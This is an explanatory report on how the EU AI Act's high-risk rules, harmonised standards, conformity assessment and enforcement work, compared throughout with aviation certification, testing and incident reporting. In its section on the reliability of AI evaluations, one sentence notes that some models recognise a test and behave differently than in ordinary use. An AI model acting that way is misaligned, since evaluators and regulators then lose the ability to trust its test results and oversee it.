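Suppose a company in Lisbon develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists eight areas of high-risk use. One is employment, which covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

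A provider can avoid the high-risk classification if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common format. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, for example by using their personal data to predict how well they will work, so software that ranks job applicants would almost certainly be high-risk. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. If it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons, which authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database.

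The Lisbon company then has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must manage the risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and make the software keep logs. It must give employers clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and correcting its products.

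The company checks all this through a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system and technical documentation comply with the Act, and that it developed the software as the documentation describes. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, registers the software and adds the CE marking, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU law.

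Nobody outside the company has to examine the software before it goes on sale, so the company has even more freedom than Boeing had with the 737 MAX. It may have to defend its assessment only if an authority later inspects the software.

The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

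### A system that recognises faces

Another company develops software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. The Act calls this remote biometric identification and classifies it as high-risk where other laws allow it. Software that only confirms that a season-ticket holder is the person named on the ticket is not in this category.

If the stadium company has fully applied harmonised technical standards that cover the Act's requirements, it can choose between internal control and a notified body, which is an outside assessor. It must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them.

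The notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It has access to the data used to train and test the software. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. If the software passes the assessment, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the software no longer meets the requirements.

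If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the provider cannot choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority, often the national data protection authority, takes the place of the notified body, so it both assesses the software before use and supervises it afterwards.

Products such as medical devices and lifts follow the assessment procedures in their own laws, with the Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

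AI in aircraft stays under aviation law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems used as safety components. EASA would therefore still certify an airliner that used AI.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not specify how many women or older workers the Lisbon company's data should include. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, leaving the technical details to harmonised standards.

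Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

A standard gains legal force in several steps. The European Commission requests it, JTC 21 drafts it, and the national standards bodies collect public comments in an enquiry. CEN and CENELEC then publish the final text. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

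Only this citation creates a presumption of conformity. In its request for the AI standards, the European Commission says that a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show what is wrong with the system. EASA's accepted ways of complying give aircraft manufacturers a similar advantage. However, an authority can act even against an AI system that complies with the Act if it still puts people at risk.

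Providers can ignore the standards and prove in another way that they comply. Both the Lisbon company and the stadium company would then have less legal certainty, and the stadium company would also have to pay a notified body. JTC 21 has influence over providers, although it cannot punish them, because the law makes following the standards the easiest way to comply.

If CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver inadequate standards, the Commission can write its own substitutes, called common specifications, which also create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write any but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

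### The standards in late 2026

Only one of the standards, EN 18286, was in force by late 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

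The table adds three important drafts. The letters "prEN" mark a draft. The dates come from DIN (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
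| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

JTC 21 is also working on standards for other requirements, including data quality and accuracy.

The standard in force covers how a provider organises its work, rather than how well its AI system performs. No cited standard covers the requirements for the software itself, so the stadium company would need a notified body if the high-risk rules applied today.

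The remaining standards may arrive only shortly before the new deadline. The quality management standard took about three months after adoption to gain legal force. If prEN 18229-1 appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, providers can rely on it from early September, three months before the rules on hiring and biometric systems begin to apply.

JTC 21 is late partly because it started work before the law was finished. The European Commission made its first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 to match the final Act. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

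The committee also could not adopt an existing international standard for quality management. The Commission rejected the obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. Many management standards cover risks to the organisation that uses them, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer, whereas the Act covers risks to other people, such as software unfairly rejecting an applicant.

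In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) assigns six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the usual final vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the planned publication dates are already in 2027.

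Some drafts were far behind schedule. The draft on logging and oversight was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but went more than 15 months late. JTC 21 finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German enquiry on that standard did not open until September 2026.

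JTC 21 also has a much broader task than ICAO had with aircraft tracking, because its risk management standard has to work for hiring software, exam grading and border control.

### The new dates and the systems they exempt

The July amendment set new dates for the high-risk requirements:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the Act's eight listed areas, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
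| AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the standards and other guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They feared that applying the rules on time would greatly increase the cost of complying.

The delay also exempts more systems, because the requirements apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, selling one unit in time exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the Lisbon company sells its ranking software to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030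 in any case.

This exemption may matter less for AI than for machines, because companies update software often. But the provider is the first to judge whether each update is a significant change. A provider might also put off a useful improvement to keep its exemption.

### Private committees and questions of rights

Some technical choices in AI standards affect people's rights. For example, software that ranks job applicants might shortlist 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women with similar qualifications. Statistics can measure the gap, but whether an employer may accept it is a legal and moral question.

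The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. The company that sells the software, rather than a private committee, therefore makes the first decision about how much unfairness is tolerable. For a hiring system, no notified body reviews that decision. Laws against discrimination still apply, though a rejected applicant may never learn how the software ranked them.

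In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how JTC 21 works. It based its argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed that the Commission must monitor how such standards are made. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to finished standards of this kind. The group concluded that people should also be able to see who writes them. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

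The Commission replied that drafts are not law until it cites them, so the rulings do not require the committee to open its meetings or papers. It argued that companies have to play a central role because they have the expertise and will use the standards. It also pointed to several safeguards:

- Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and review the finished standards.
- Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
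- Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.
- EU grants help groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses to take part.

These groups have some influence. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management. But the Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

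The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge of industry dominance, because the Commission has no official statistics of its own and the independents may include consultants who work for large companies. A headcount also does not measure influence, since a big company can pay someone to attend every meeting. But the complainants cannot easily prove dominance either, because the committee does not publish its experts' affiliations.

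Trade unions and employers have a particular interest in standards for hiring software. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents both, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not interfere with workers' rights. This will be hard to achieve, because a useful standard for hiring software has to address how the software could harm job applicants.

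The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the concerns about secrecy significant because the standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, letter, April 2026). Her inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she also asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

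Political responsibility is less clear in JTC 21 than in ICAO, where governments vote on each standard. National standards bodies appoint JTC 21's experts, and Commission officials have no vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, but rejecting one after years of work would leave providers waiting even longer for a standard they can use.

### Who supervises providers and assessors

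The Act divides supervision among six kinds of body:

| Body | Main task | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying authority (national) | Designates and monitors notified bodies | Can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation |
| Notified body | Assesses some systems before sale | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Market surveillance authority (national) | Checks systems on the market | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and national law provides for fines |
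| AI Office (part of the Commission) | Supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and can impose fines |
| European AI Board | Brings together the member states to coordinate and advise | None |
| Union AI testing support structures | Test systems and give technical advice on request | None |

EU law already gives national authorities and the AI Office the power to enforce AI rules. A European body limited to standards and assessments would work alongside them and could pass its findings to them.

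The testing support structures most closely resemble a testing body without enforcement power. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one. It would test AI systems for market surveillance authorities and give independent advice to those authorities, the Commission and the Board. An authority with few AI specialists could, for example, ask it to examine the Lisbon company's ranking software, then decide for itself whether to act on the results.

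If the Portuguese authority found that the software put people's rights at risk, it could order the company to correct the software or take it off the market within 15 working days. If the company did not comply, the authority could ban the software in Portugal and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objected within three months, the other countries would also have to restrict it. In aviation, by contrast, each country can choose whether to copy another country's ban on an airline.

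The maximum fines depend on the offence and the company's worldwide annual turnover:

| Offence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way that the Act prohibits | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking the rules for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion that broke the rules for high-risk systems could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could face at most €150,000.

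These powers can be used only where the responsible authorities exist. Each of the 27 member states was due to have a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority in place by August 2025. The July 2026 amendment cites delays in setting up both the authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment, but does not say how many authorities or notified bodies are in place.

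Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The amendment introduces codes that specify what each body may assess. To assess the stadium software, for instance, a notified body would probably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video.

To ease the shortage, the amendment lets some notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. This does not help the stadium company, because its software is not part of such a product. If there are too few notified bodies for biometric systems in December 2027 and the standards are still incomplete, the company may be unable to sell a new system legally.

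### The AI Office's power to inspect and fine

The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second covers systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

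If the Lisbon company built its ranking software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it. If it used another company's model, the Portuguese authority would. In both cases, national authorities would supervise the employers, unless an employer belonged to the same corporate group as the provider.

The rule for general-purpose models has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products such as medical devices, for systems that help run critical infrastructure, and for systems used in the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

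The AI Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Until the high-risk requirements take effect, the Office can use these powers only to enforce other parts of the Act, such as the ban on certain uses of AI.

The AI Office can demand documents and access to an AI system, enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, with police support where necessary. A national court may have to authorise the inspection. It can check whether the measures are excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

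Before acting against a company it believes has broken the rules, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding. Otherwise the AI Office can order corrections and impose fines up to the limits in the Act. It can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

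Unlike EASA, the AI Office can both investigate companies and fine them. This avoids the delay of passing a case between bodies, but it makes the company's right to respond and the Court's review more important.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will. If the Office declines, it must give reasons, but the national authority cannot take over the case.

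The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for assessing these systems before they go on sale, but only if they are high-risk and need an outside assessment. The systems it assesses will probably be mostly biometric, because the AI Office does not supervise general-purpose AI built into products such as medical devices, and most other high-risk systems do not need an outside assessor.

The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, so the AI Office does not have to run them itself. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. If a notified body performs badly, the Commission can immediately withdraw the task. For these systems, the EU has therefore given the same institution responsibility for assessment and the power to punish.

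## Whether AI can be tested as reliably as aircraft

Assessors of high-risk AI systems need test results that still hold once the systems are in use. When EASA certifies an airliner, it can rely on a fixed design, stated operating conditions, numerical limits on failure, requirements that engineers can trace through the software, and control over later changes. AI systems meet some of these conditions better than others, and small, single-task systems meet them better than chatbots do.

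### Where "one in a billion" comes from

In aviation, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be. A catastrophic failure, which could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". In practice this means no more than one per billion flight hours on average, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

The number comes from a rough calculation. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth. That gives a target of one per ten million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident:

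1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Nobody can confirm this by test flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is.

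The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the same neural network will usually misread the same image in the same way, so the second copy adds little protection. Ordinary software has this problem too, so aviation standards set five levels of rigour for developing and checking it rather than assigning it a failure rate. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. It would be unfair to demand a measured one-in-a-billion failure rate from AI when conventional aircraft software does not have one.

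Many AI systems also have far less demanding targets, which testers can check directly. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that hiring software makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases would therefore take about 3,000 error-free trials, which is feasible. It is harder to find 3,000 test applicants who resemble the people who will apply.

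### Fixed designs and stated operating conditions

A provider can freeze a trained model so that it stops learning. Both EASA and the FAA want this for their first approvals, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins.

Even a frozen model can give varying answers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Developers can suppress this variation in a laboratory, but often not in real use. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require stable measurements rather than identical outputs. Two laboratories testing a chatbot would then have to find similar error rates, but the chatbot would not have to give both laboratories the same sentences.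 Variation is less of a problem for the models that aircraft manufacturers have in mind, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as responding consistently to similar inputs.

The model is also only part of the design. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can become more capable after training if it gets more computing power for each answer or access to software tools. Testers who examine only the model therefore learn little about a product that lets it search the internet and send emails.

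An aircraft's operating envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and other conditions in which it may fly. The AI equivalent is the operational design domain (ODD). In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to show that their tests cover the whole domain, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found no standard engineering method for doing so. The paper's method divides each variable into small ranges, removes combinations that are impossible or do not affect safety, and checks that at least one test falls into each remaining combination.

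One system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft has only five variables. Even so, dividing relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60 gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6,144,000 combinations, before counting the fifth variable, the system's previous instruction. When tried on this system, one method cut the number of combinations to check by roughly 60 per cent. Ten variables of 32 ranges each would give more than a quadrillion combinations.

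Hiring software is even harder to test, because the method needs variables that testers can put in order, such as speed or brightness, and job titles and universities have no natural order. Covering every combination also does not prove that the system works. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a test can fall within a range without revealing a fault there.

### Why running all the code proves little

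The aviation software standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace requirements to the code and tests, and the code back to the requirements. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect even if it works.

Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. For the most critical software they use a strict measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. Every condition that feeds into a decision must be shown to change the outcome on its own. Take a warning that should sound if a door is open *and* the aircraft is moving:

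| Door open | Aircraft moving | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Silent |
| Yes | No | Silent |

Comparing the first two tests isolates the effect of the door, and comparing the first and third isolates the effect of movement. If engineers forgot to write the second condition, the third test would expose the mistake.

A neural network has no written conditions like these. It multiplies and adds numbers called weights, which training has adjusted, and nobody can point to the weight that implements a particular requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that one test case can achieve "100% coverage", because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A network that recognises runways could reach 100% coverage after being tested on one photograph.

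Stricter measures of test coverage can be too hard to satisfy. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full coverage is trivial to achieve for one common type of neuron but practically impossible for another, which switches on or off depending on its input. A hundred neurons of the second type have up to 2<sup>100</sup> on-off patterns, or about a million trillion trillion.

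A mathematical proof covers every input in a defined range, including those nobody tested. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers proved ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But before a property can be proved, someone has to state it precisely, which is much easier for "do not turn towards the other aircraft" than for "treat applicants fairly".

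Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern an AI system, since these can be checked for gaps even if the model cannot. In a related study, Zietsman found that 37 per cent of such documents fell below a quality threshold. The threshold comes from a framework that Zietsman promotes, and even complete instructions do not guarantee that a model will follow them.

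### What an update does to a test result

Suppose a new version of a model reduces its errors on 10,000 test cases from 500 to 400. It may have corrected 300 old errors and made 200 new ones. An employer that had tested the old version on its own applicants could not assume that the results still held, even though the new version is better on average.

With conventional software, engineers can often trace a change to the functions it affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a neural network can shift many of its weights at once, which makes side effects harder to rule out. Aviation's rules for the software tools that engineers use in certification offer a useful principle, which is that the user must analyse the impact of any change to a tool and requalify it where necessary. If only the tool's environment changes, the user must show that the new environment is equivalent.

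Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. Bisconti and Galisai recommend deciding in advance which changes need only monitoring and which need a formal reassessment. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical AI describe planned changes, along with the performance limits that would trigger a new review. The AI Act treats planned changes to learning systems similarly. This approach works best for routine retraining on newer data, because nobody can plan for the effects of replacing the whole model.

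### The same software, different applicants

Suppose the Lisbon company's software must recognise at least 90 per cent of qualified job applicants. The company tests it on 1,000 qualified people, 100 of whom have had a long career break. It then sells the same version to a hospital where half the qualified applicants have had such a break.

| Qualified applicants recognised | No career break | Career break | Total |
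|---|---|---|---|
| Company's test | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |
| Hospital | 475 of 500 (95%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 775 of 1,000 (77.5%) |

The software passes the company's test but misses the target at the hospital, although its accuracy for each group is the same in both places. The test result was correct, but only for a population in which career breaks were rare.

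Reporting results by group would have revealed the problem if the testers had recorded career breaks and had enough people in each group. With 100 people, the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and with ten people it would be about 30 points.

### Why nobody has set a number for fairness

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that the people writing European AI standards were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions should be made through the democratic process.

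Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission could set thresholds for particular uses. For example, the Commission might require further investigation if a hiring system's scores consistently differed by 20 per cent between groups such as men and women. This threshold is a workable trigger for an inquiry, but it does not define discrimination.

Testing AI for fairness is difficult partly because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a job requires a licence that 50 per cent of older applicants and 40 per cent of younger ones hold. Software that identified licence holders perfectly would shortlist younger applicants at a rate one-fifth lower than older ones. It would be fair if judged by how well it recognises qualified people, but unfair if judged by whether it shortlists both groups at the same rate.

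General AI standards cannot set one acceptable error rate for every use. Bisconti and Galisai observe that an error rate that is tolerable in moderating online content could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to set out testing methods and sector-specific standards to set the limits. The EU has written precise limits before, and Pouget and Zuhdi cite its specifications for HIV and coronavirus tests, which give the number of experiments to run and the results a test must achieve. But a laboratory can establish whether a blood sample contains a virus much more easily than someone assessing a hiring system can establish who deserved the job.

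Aviation regulators derived their failure target from the existing accident rate. A regulator of AI hiring tools could likewise start from how often human recruiters reject qualified people. But using that rate as the target would mean accepting any illegal discrimination in the recruiters' decisions.

### How reliable current AI evaluations are

Most recent evidence on AI evaluations concerns benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), mainly those for language models. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance.

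*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research documenting two other problems, contamination and the manipulation of public rankings. Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. On rankings, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4.

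Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if nobody cheats on the test. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Keeping test questions secret helps with contamination, but it may not be enough. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies and customers. Secret tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, though a real market might behave differently. Dave and colleagues also note that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them, as providers will pay notified bodies.

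Some models can recognise a test, so their behaviour during an evaluation may differ from their behaviour in ordinary use.

These findings do not fully apply to high-risk systems. A company that builds a small model to rank CVs can test it on real applications that were not in its training data. If the company builds the product on a general-purpose language model instead, it faces more of these problems.

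### EASA's attempt to bridge the gap

EASA has spent several years adapting certification to machine learning. Its approach, called learning assurance, supplements the usual software checks with checks on the training data, the training process and the finished model. Applicants must show that the data represent the intended operating conditions, estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs, and demonstrate that installing it on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

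In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that explores a wider range of AI but is guidance rather than a proposed rule.

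| | November 2025 proposal | June 2026 draft concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Assists people or works with them | Adds advanced automation, with limited or no human intervention |
| Techniques | Machine learning from labelled or unlabelled data | Adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) |
| Consultation | Closed in March 2026 | Closed on 12 August 2026 |

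Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's 2025 proposal left generative AI for later. The 2026 paper covers large language models, according to the website mefby, but excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do almost any task. EASA (2026) said when announcing the paper that the paper would allow for operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

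Neither document is binding yet. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or published a second one applying it to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's plan lists the rules this work could affect, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and airports.

Industry is writing a companion standard, ED-324, with European and American regulators taking part. Its planned publication slipped from mid-2026 to 31 December, and it was still a draft in early October, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records. The first edition covers only software levels C and D, where failures have less serious consequences. EASA said it would at first refuse machine learning in parts that need level A or B. Aviation therefore has not solved how to test AI for the functions where failure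 is most dangerous, and is keeping AI out of them for now.

The FAA has started with individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a conventional calculation with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA agreed on a method for approving it at level D, since a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on measuring the finished one. European AI standards could develop the same weakness, because the only one in force covers the provider's quality management.

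EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the amount of evidence should depend on how much people rely on the AI. If someone independently checks all of an AI tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. But EASA warned that having a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own, because people can trust a system too much or too little. For example, a recruiter who never looks at the applicants the software ranked last is not checking all of its output.

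### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

Certification misses some faults, so countries also investigate what goes wrong in service. Under ICAO's standards, the state where an accident happens must investigate it, and the investigators must be independent. Their only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative.

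In October 2002, three months after the Überlingen collision and long before their final report, the German investigators recommended that pilots always follow their collision-avoidance device, even if a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO changed its procedures to make this clear in November 2003. Pilots worldwide could benefit without waiting for a court to decide who was responsible for the collision.

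People can learn the same lesson from near misses, before anyone dies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

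Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety incidents. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. Under certain conditions, the FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA's role matters because it has no power over pilots' licences.

EU law requires aviation staff to report certain incidents within 72 hours. It generally protects them from punishment by their employers for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Criminal law still applies. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, over the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen, even though the accident investigation had not sought to assign blame.

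### Reporting AI incidents to the authority that can fine

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The table compares this duty with the two aviation systems.

| | Aviation accident investigation | EU aviation incident reporting | AI Act serious-incident duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Accidents and serious incidents | Specified safety events, including near misses | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
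| Deadline | Final report within a year if possible | First report within 72 hours | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| Who investigates | Independent investigators | The company, with oversight by the authority | The provider, with oversight by the authority |
| Protection | Does not assign blame or liability | Protects staff who make honest mistakes | No general protection from fines for the provider |

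The AI Act contains some safeguards. After an incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authority. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches. Authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the violation.

Even so, a provider that reports an incident gives evidence to an authority that can fine it, so a company unsure whether its software caused the harm has a reason to interpret the reporting duty narrowly. The duty also leaves out near misses, such as when a recruiter notices in time that the software has rejected every applicant with a foreign degree.

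In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kris Shrishak (2023) proposed a voluntary, confidential system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. It could complement the AI Act's reporting duty. Reports of serious harm would still be mandatory and go to the authority, while reports of near misses would go to a body that cannot punish anyone.

Aviation is a better precedent for protecting individuals who report mistakes than for protecting companies. Reporting doesn't protect a pilot who acted deliberately, and passengers can still sue the airline. If an AI company could escape all liability by reporting promptly, it would have less reason to prevent harm. Reports would also be of limited use without records of what the AI system did. Bisconti and Galisai recommend tamper-resistant logs of the system's inputs, outputs and model version, which would serve much the same purpose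 as an aircraft's flight recorder.

### Whether AI standards can improve through use

Early aviation standards were also crude, which is a good reason not to wait for perfect AI tests. The FAA's first circular on analysing the safety of aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), appeared about three decades after the first jet airliners. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target depends on a guess that an aircraft has 100 potentially fatal failures.

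Regulators also worked with unfinished guidance for years. According to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*, experts drafted a revision in 2002, and the FAA and EASA let manufacturers use it even though the FAA had not formally issued it. The FAA issued the official revision, *AC 25.1309-1B*, only in 2024.

AI is easier to test and correct than aircraft in some ways. Testers can run a hiring system on thousands of past applications in a day, and a provider can correct every customer's copy at once, while an airline fleet may take years to modify.

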